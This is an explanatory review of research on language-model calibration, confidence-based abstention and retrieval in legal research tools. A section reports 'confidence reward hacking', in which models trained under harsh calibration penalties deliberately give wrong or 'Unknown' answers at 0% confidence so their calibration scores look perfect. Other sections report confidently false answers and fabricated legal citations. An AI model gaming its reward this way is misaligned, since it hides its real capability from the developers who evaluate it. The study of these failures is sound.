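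The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 83% of the time with an ECE of 0.086. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time with an ECE of 0.069. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the difference in ECE is small compared with the variation between runs, and both models had a Brier score of 0.103. Claude Opus 4.5 is a clearer example. It was more accurate than the small GPT-5 Nano (75% against 71%) but had a higher ECE (0.141 against 0.083).

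Some of the remaining error was underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 stated too little confidence on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable facts, strong models tended to state 25%, the figure for a pure guess, but were right far more often than that, perhaps because they picked up clues in how the options were written. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 28% of those questions right. The tester also had the lowest ECE of all, 0.053.

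More reasoning may also help. GPT-5's Brier score fell from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, while its accuracy stayed almost the same. The score was 0.121 at high effort, so the benefit seems to level off.

Overconfidence persists when a model judges its own answers. A June 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six open models identical answers, attributed either to the model or to the user, and asked how likely each was to be correct. On MMLU, the models' stated percentages were on average 18 points higher for answers attributed to the model. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, at 11 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have raised confidence in the users' answers instead.

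This suggests that anyone can improve a model's calibration by copying its answer into a new message, presenting it as their own, and asking for a probability. For the open models, this lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.179 on average on MMLU, and by 0.148 when the questions had no listed options. The percentages were still too high, however. A model's confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

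## Reasoning models rewarded for honest confidence

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely on problems with answers that software can check, such as mathematics. The model attempts each problem many times and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way still come out overconfident, and a reward model that favours confident wording cannot be the cause, because this training involves no human preferences.

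This happens because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The reward for a guess also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing in the training ties that confidence to the chance of being right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

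reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer.

### Why honesty earns the most

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it disappears when q equals p, leaving an expected reward of p². With p = 0.6, stating 60% therefore gives 0.36. Stating 100% reduces the reward to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and understating confidence at 20% reduces it by the same amount.

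The reward must also favour correct answers, because a model can minimise the Brier penalty alone by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that response earns 0, while a real attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

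### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs per question. The researchers had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that some questions would warrant low confidence. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

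They compared RLCR with ordinary 1-or-0 training, and with a remedy that needs more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model is trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are question sets from outside the training data, including trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
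|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | 1-or-0 reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 1-or-0 reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 1-or-0 reward plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

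RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, RLCR and the classifier tied on ECE, but the classifier was clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tasks and needed only one model.

The drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it sounds, because the ordinary model stated nearly 100% confidence for everything. Replacing every figure with 63% would have fixed its ECE and cut its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR improves on this crude recalibration mainly by varying its confidence between questions, so that it tends to be higher when the answer is right, as the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 shows.

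An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still poor. When the RLCR model gave several incompatible answers to the same question over repeated attempts on those tasks, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, though by less than the ordinary model's did. Average calibration scores can also mislead. On one set of common-sense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the ordinary model, which gave 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question, looked well calibrated by accident.

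Most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR models write a short passage about what might be wrong with their answer before they state a confidence. Asking the ordinary model for such a passage lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the passage from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the ordinary model's 92. A developer who pays by the token might well accept the higher ECE in exchange for shorter responses.

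The size of the gain depends on the starting model. RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3 8B.

Such training can cause problems that calibration figures don't show. In one variant, Damani and colleagues first taught the mathematics model to describe its doubts better, using 500 examples from a stronger model. The resulting model had the best calibration of all on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary model. It often found the right answer in its working and then gave a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

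### When giving up pays better

RLCR's reward sits at the edge of what is safe. Suppose a developer wants better calibration still and doubles the penalty:

reward = c − 2(q − c)²

For any given answer, the model still does best by stating the true chance p that the answer is correct, but its expected reward is now p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating that chance gives an expected reward of −0.12. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

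Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Damani and colleagues had already produced it in a toy guessing game by replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty. The model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero but its calibration was perfect. The same penalty did little harm on HotpotQA, which left it unclear whether the problem arises with realistic questions.

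Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets with a range of rewards. HotpotQA-Modified is their version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs missing at random, and BigMath and DeepMath are sets of maths problems. The figures are accuracies.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
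| 1 or 0 | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| RLCR | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Brier penalty only, nothing for being right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled penalty reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

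The theory fits other results less well. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on the easy problems, although ordinary training gets 53% of them right and the doubled penalty should not discourage a model with better than even odds. Perhaps the odds were worse early in training and the model stopped trying, which left it no successes to learn from. On the hard BigMath problems, the model kept trying even though it was right only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking sets in.

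Developers cannot detect this fault from calibration figures, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score of zero. They may also miss it in overall accuracy if gains on easy questions outweigh losses on the hard ones the model no longer tries to solve. To detect it, they have to track accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.

### Conditions for a safe reward

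Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards avoid this fault. Let R(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and W(q) the reward for a wrong one. They require that R never falls and W never rises as q increases, that stating the true chance of being right earns the highest expected reward, and that this expected reward never falls as the true chance rises.

The honesty requirement fixes how R and W must change together. When q equals the true chance p, a slight increase in q must gain as much on right answers as it loses on wrong ones:

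p × R′(p) = −(1 − p) × W′(p)

where R′ and W′ are the slopes. Under RLCR at 60%, the slope is 0.8 for right answers and −1.2 for wrong ones, and 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 1.2 are both 0.48.

The last requirement needs only one check. The expected reward for honesty changes with p at the rate R(p) − W(p), which is smallest at zero because R never falls and W never rises. So a right answer stated with 0% confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Under RLCR both earn 0, which just passes. With the doubled penalty, the right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails. The logarithmic penalty also fails, because the penalty on a right answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero. A developer can fix this by shrinking the penalty to about a fifth and not allowing confidences below about 0.5%. With the smaller penalty, accuracy was about the same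 as with ordinary training on all four datasets.

The plain 1-or-0 reward passes the weak form of these conditions because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so stating confidence honestly does as well as anything else. A reward can therefore be safe against hacking without making a model calibrated. Training with such a reward can also go badly. The Brier-log hybrid passes even the strict conditions, but training with it reached only 29% on the hard DeepMath problems, against 42% for ordinary training.

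### Choosing which way to err

No trained model's stated confidence exactly matches its chance of being right, but a developer can choose a safe reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues arrange their rewards on a scale from overconfident to underconfident. The table uses their formulas to show how much expected reward a model loses by stating 80% or 40% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

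| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The hybrid gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with just under 1 under RLCR. In the experiments, models trained with rewards nearer the underconfident end of the scale tended to state lower confidence relative to their accuracy. The exception was a Qwen3 model on DeepMath, which often failed to put its answers in the required format. A developer of a medical assistant might prefer the underconfident end, but the effect was not consistent, and all the models tested were small.

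### Telling the model how sure it must be

RLCR asks for a number and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues instead puts a confidence target t into the question, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces the left side to p − t, so the break-even point is t. Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviourally calibrated" if it answers and abstains correctly at every target, even if it never states a probability.

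The proposal is mainly about tests, because developers choose between models and training methods by benchmark scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how counting only right answers affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tested this safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the usual scoring and then with a stated penalty of 1 for errors, which corresponds to a target of 50%.

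| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Accuracy with safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. When the penalty for errors was stated, the safeguard improved every score. The models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 (targets of 75% and 90%), all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

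### Training on the targets

Models that respond too weakly to a stated target could be trained to follow it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at ByteDance with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They drew a random target for each mathematics problem, put it in the prompt and rewarded the model by the formula above. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target was. It refused questions even when the target was zero and a wrong guess carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers when the target was 100%. Wu and colleagues say the training failed because the random targets made the reward too noisy for the model to learn a consistent policy.

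In their second attempt, Wu and colleagues removed the target from the prompt. The model states a confidence q, and software abstains on its behalf if q is below the user's target t. Because any target might apply, the reward is averaged over all of them. To keep penalties from growing without limit, they rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the break-even point at t.

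If all targets are equally likely, a share q of them lies below the stated confidence, and the answer counts for those targets. For the remaining share, 1 − q, the software abstains and earns q on average, because the targets between q and 1 average (1 + q)/2. Across all targets, a right answer therefore earns q + q(1 − q) = 2q − q² on average, and a wrong one earns −q + q(1 − q) = −q². These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so RLCR amounts to training on every confidence target at once, without the noise of drawing them one at a time.

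This version did better than ordinary training on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. A smoothed version of the ECE was 0.177 instead of 0.560, AUROC was 0.902 instead of 0.786, and accuracy was 39.5% instead of 36.1%. GPT-5 was far more accurate, at 68%, and about as well calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.160, but its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.706.

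The critic, a second network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict the reward, was even better calibrated. Its prediction for the finished answer had a calibration error of 0.061. Using this prediction requires no change to the reward and no extra text, but the developer has to keep the critic after training and run it.

Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The evidence for this is thinner. The model's AUROC rose from 0.561 before training to 0.704, so its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But it was right only 5.8% of the time and its calibration error was 0.459, which means its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%. Wu and colleagues describe this error as on a par with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) and Grok 4, but Grok 4's was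 0.307. A user who set a target of 50% would still have received many wrong answers. On these questions, the critic was worse calibrated than the stated confidence, with an error of 0.665.

### Objections to confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues argue that the incentive to guess would remain even if models improved or learned to search the web, because some questions have no findable answer, such as a private person's unlisted birthday. This seems right, though better models will have fewer occasions to guess.

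In practice, hardly anyone types a confidence target into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests, which state no penalty, are closer to real use in this respect. They also concede that such tests, unlike theirs, could measure whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about a lift's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym. The ByteDance design partly meets the objection, because a company can set the target in software for each use without customers seeing it, but somebody still has to choose the target.

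Kalai and colleagues argue that an arbitrary choice of confidence target is harmless if the test states the target. When a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt and score best at every setting.

The hardest objection is that some answers are neither right nor wrong as a whole. A biography may contain forty true statements and two false ones, and a good adviser would often say "probably" instead of refusing. Kalai and colleagues accept that three grades are too few. Wu and colleagues tried to extend the method by having the model attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, while rewarding it only on whether the final answer was right. Using the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole solution worked best for judging single steps.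 The calibration error per step fell from 0.456 to 0.258 and AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.788. An error of 0.258 is still too large for a reader to rely on, and mathematics is a favourable case because one false step usually spoils the whole answer, which one false statement in a biography would not do.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal does neither, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the scoring rule for a 50% target, except that the models' instructions need not mention it. At launch, only three models scored above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points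 because of its low rate of hallucination (confident false answers), while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because of their greater knowledge.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, but the most accurate model is still not the one that hallucinates least. In the latest figures from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In an earlier set of results, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

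The definition explains how a tiny model can do so well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This metric covers only the questions a model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or with a refusal. Despite its name, it is not the share of the model's answers that are false.

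Two hypothetical models each face 100 questions. The first gets 79 right and guesses wrongly on the other 21, so its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't get right) is 100%. The second gets 10 right, gives 7 wrong answers and refuses the other 83, for a rate of 7/90, or about 8%. But the first model's answers are right 79% of the time, and the second's only 59% (10 out of 17). Their net scores, right answers minus wrong ones, are 58 and 3. Someone who wants a model that admits ignorance would pick the second, while someone who wants to trust the answers they receive would pick the first. Neither model has stated a probability, so the test cannot show whether either would pass at a target of 90%.

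## Legal research tools that look up sources before answering

Rewarding honest confidence can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer, while retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, can supply the missing facts. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. Lawyers particularly need this because they must support each point with an authority, such as a statute or a court decision, and chatbots working from memory often invent them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also cites a finding that GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, so newer models have not reliably solved the problem.

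The two companies that dominate US legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), released assistants with retrieval in late 2023 and early 2024. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested these claims in the spring of 2024.

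### The Stanford test

The researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only guides by the company's own lawyers. They put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

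Legal experts then graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They marked it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing anything, and as accurate only if it was correct and properly supported. Another grader independently re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

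| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal research tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions, but a tool that often fails to answer has fewer chances to be wrong. When Magesh and colleagues looked only at direct responses, neither Thomson Reuters tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

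The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool is the closest match, since it appears to run on GPT-4. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably increased its errors. Westlaw's answers were also long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement.

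### How errors survive each step

Retrieval has four steps, and an error can get through any of them.

The software turns the user's question into a search query, which can take legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

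Many systems convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar, then fetch the nearest passages. Similar text may still be irrelevant. Asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther. In law, a passage must also come from the right court, place and period. Lexis+ AI stated an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, and cited a case that described the old standard. No court had overturned the cited case, so checking its status would not have revealed the error.

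The model can misread a relevant passage that the tool has retrieved. Court opinions describe the losing side's arguments, and Westlaw's tool sometimes reported these as the ruling. For example, it claimed that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument. If the retrieved passages don't settle the question, the model has to decline to answer or fill the gap from memory.

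These tools can cite a real source for a claim that it does not support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that this happened often with the Westlaw and Lexis assistants. Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the tool omits citations that readers could have used to catch the error.

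The researchers used the documents each tool had fetched to work out the likely causes of its hallucinations. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
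| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool mainly needed to read its sources better.

A database search easily exposes an invented case, but checking whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for takes longer, because someone has to read it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging whether the cited authority supports each important claim, given the jurisdiction, date and type of court, and not just whether the authority exists.

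### The vendors' replies and later tests

Thomson Reuters first told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the researchers should have used AI-Assisted Research instead of Ask Practical Law AI, which it said was not meant for researching primary law. The company had denied the researchers access to that tool three times. It granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research then hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other tools.

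In a second reply, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to be challenging and did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. But outsiders cannot check the 90% figure without the company's questions and grading.

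LexisNexis replied that it had promised real linked citations, not perfection, and that a newer version addressed many of the problems. A promise of real citations is much narrower than what a reader might take "hallucination-free" to mean, because an answer with a real citation can still be wrong, as the abortion-law answer was.

A later test by Vals AI, *VLAIR* (2025), had more encouraging results. Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal products and to ChatGPT with web search. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. All four beat a group of lawyers working without generative AI. However, the questions came with a note of which jurisdiction to search, which removed one source of error. The results also don't cover the legal tools in the Stanford study, because vendors could withdraw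 before publication. All the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider reported in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Lawyers still need to check the output of CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, as a recent Sixth Circuit case shows. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel to draft appeal briefs. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the lawyer was at fault for not checking the output.

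### More accurate and more overconfident

The Stanford test measured accuracy but did not record stated confidence, so expected calibration error (ECE) can't be calculated from its results. Retrieval can raise accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose a model without documents answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 50 right. With retrieval, it finds passages that contain the answers to 60 of the questions, and it gets 54 of those right, plus 12 of the other 40. Accuracy rises from 50% to 66%. But if every search returns a passage that looks relevant, and the model therefore states 95% confidence on all 100 questions, its ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.29.

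Setting the confidence of every answer to 66% would bring the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but it would hide the difference between the first group, where 90% of answers are right, and the second, where only 30% are. The loss from giving both groups the same confidence is called grouping loss, and reducing it requires a way to tell whether the retrieved passages settle the question.

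*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test in which passages are sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it while the system is in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

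The researchers then compared how models answered with sufficient and insufficient passages. The last two columns of the table leave out abstentions.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient passages | Wrong answers, insufficient passages | Share of answers right, sufficient | Share of answers right, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 87% | 60% |
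| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 96% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 19% | 82% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 35% | 74% | 22% |

When the passages didn't contain enough information, the models declined to answer at least half of the questions, but most of them were usually wrong when they did answer. There were only 52 such questions, and the models date from 2024.

Retrieval also made models abstain less often. When documents were supplied, the share of questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o's hardly changed, going from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any passage at all may raise a model's confidence, which would produce the pattern in the example above.

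### Deciding when to abstain

A model that abstained whenever the retrieved passages were insufficient would withhold many right answers. On larger question sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of the correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, and for others the model could supply the missing fact without the passages.

Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of being right. They fit a logistic regression to labelled examples:

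log-odds of a wrong answer = a + b × self-rated probability + c × sufficiency

where sufficiency is 1 or 0. This is Platt scaling with a second input. The owner then chooses how high the predicted risk must be before the system abstains.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, the combination raised its accuracy on those questions by more than 5 percentage points compared with using self-rated confidence alone. For Gemma, the gain exceeded 10 points on its highest-confidence questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, a harder dataset whose questions require combining up to four facts, and the fitted value of c was zero.

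Leaving the model unchanged also avoids the risks of further training. The researchers tried teaching Mistral 7B to abstain by replacing a fifth of its training answers with "I don't know", choosing questions whose passages didn't contain enough information to answer them. On Musique, it then abstained on 2% of questions, down from 12%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

### Confidence that ignores a harder search

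Newer models run their own searches and can keep looking until they find enough evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six of them on invented finance and insurance documents, using 41 questions that each needed two to five linked lookups. Each model tried every question three times with only the documents that contained the answer and three times with those documents mixed with irrelevant ones, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

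| Answers stated with 90–100% confidence | Number | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, plain evidence | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried evidence | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, plain evidence | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, buried evidence | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Burying the evidence raised the number of tool calls GPT-5.6-sol made per question from 5.8 to 18.4 but hardly changed its confidence. It gave 25 answers after its search budget had run out, and only 11 were right. It stated less than 90% confidence only five times in that condition, so it gave at least 20 of those 25 answers with 90% confidence or more.

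Recalibration could lower GPT-5.6-sol's confidence from 98% to about 82%, but the model would still give nearly every answer about the same confidence. Claude Fable 5's much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy shows that models that search need not be this overconfident.

The gaps may be somewhat overstated, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong when they were in an unexpected format, such as a date written differently. The test also has few questions, and three attempts at the same question are not independent.

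### Looking things up only when unsure

Searching takes time and money, so a developer might let the model answer from memory when it is confident and search only when it is not. The running example shows how overconfidence can make the model skip searches that are worth paying for. The model's 500 answers at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, and its 500 at 85% are right 60% of the time. Suppose a lookup costs $3 and gives the right answer 90% of the time on any question, while a mistake costs $20. If the model has a chance p of answering correctly from memory, a lookup saves 20 × (0.9 − p) dollars in expected mistakes. That is more than $3 only when p is below 75%, so lookups are worthwhile for the second group, but the model would skip them if it relied on its stated confidence of 85%.

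| Policy | Lookups | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up when stated confidence is below 75% | 0 | 300 | $6,000 |
| Look up every question | 1,000 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Look up when recalibrated confidence is below 75% | 500 | 150 | $4,500 |
| Look up when a separate signal calls for it | 340 | 134 | $3,700 |

The overconfident model never searches, so the policy costs as much as having no search. Recalibration makes the model search on the half of its answers it is less confident in, but it still skips the 100 mistakes among its most confident answers. The last row shows a hypothetical separate signal that flags two-thirds of the answers that would be wrong and a fifth of those that would be right. It does better than recalibration because it separates wrong answers from right ones more accurately. If the signal cost 80 cents per question to run, the total cost would match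 that of recalibration.

A model is likely to be confidently wrong about law that has been overruled. Much of its training text may describe the old law as settled, so the model can be too confident to trigger a search. Asking the question twice and searching if the answers disagree would not help if the model repeats the old law both times. A fixed rule would help, such as always searching when a question asks for the current law or for an authority. Such rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they miss any kind of question their designer did not foresee.

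In legal research, skipping lookups rarely saves enough to justify the risk. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6-sol cost about 29 cents per question even when the evidence was buried. At 30 cents a lookup, searching on every question would be the cheapest policy in the table, at $2,300. Selective lookup makes more sense for services that answer huge numbers of casual questions, where mistakes do little harm. Law firms spend more on the time lawyers take to read the cited cases, and Magesh and colleagues warn that checking every claim could cancel the time the tool saves.

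A tool that searches on every question still has to decide when to stop. Joren and colleagues suggest using their sufficiency test to decide whether to search again, so the decision depends on the passages instead of the model's confidence. But their definition of sufficiency allows passages that contain a wrong answer, so an overruled case could pass. A legal version would also have to check whether each case, and any older case it relies on, is still good law.

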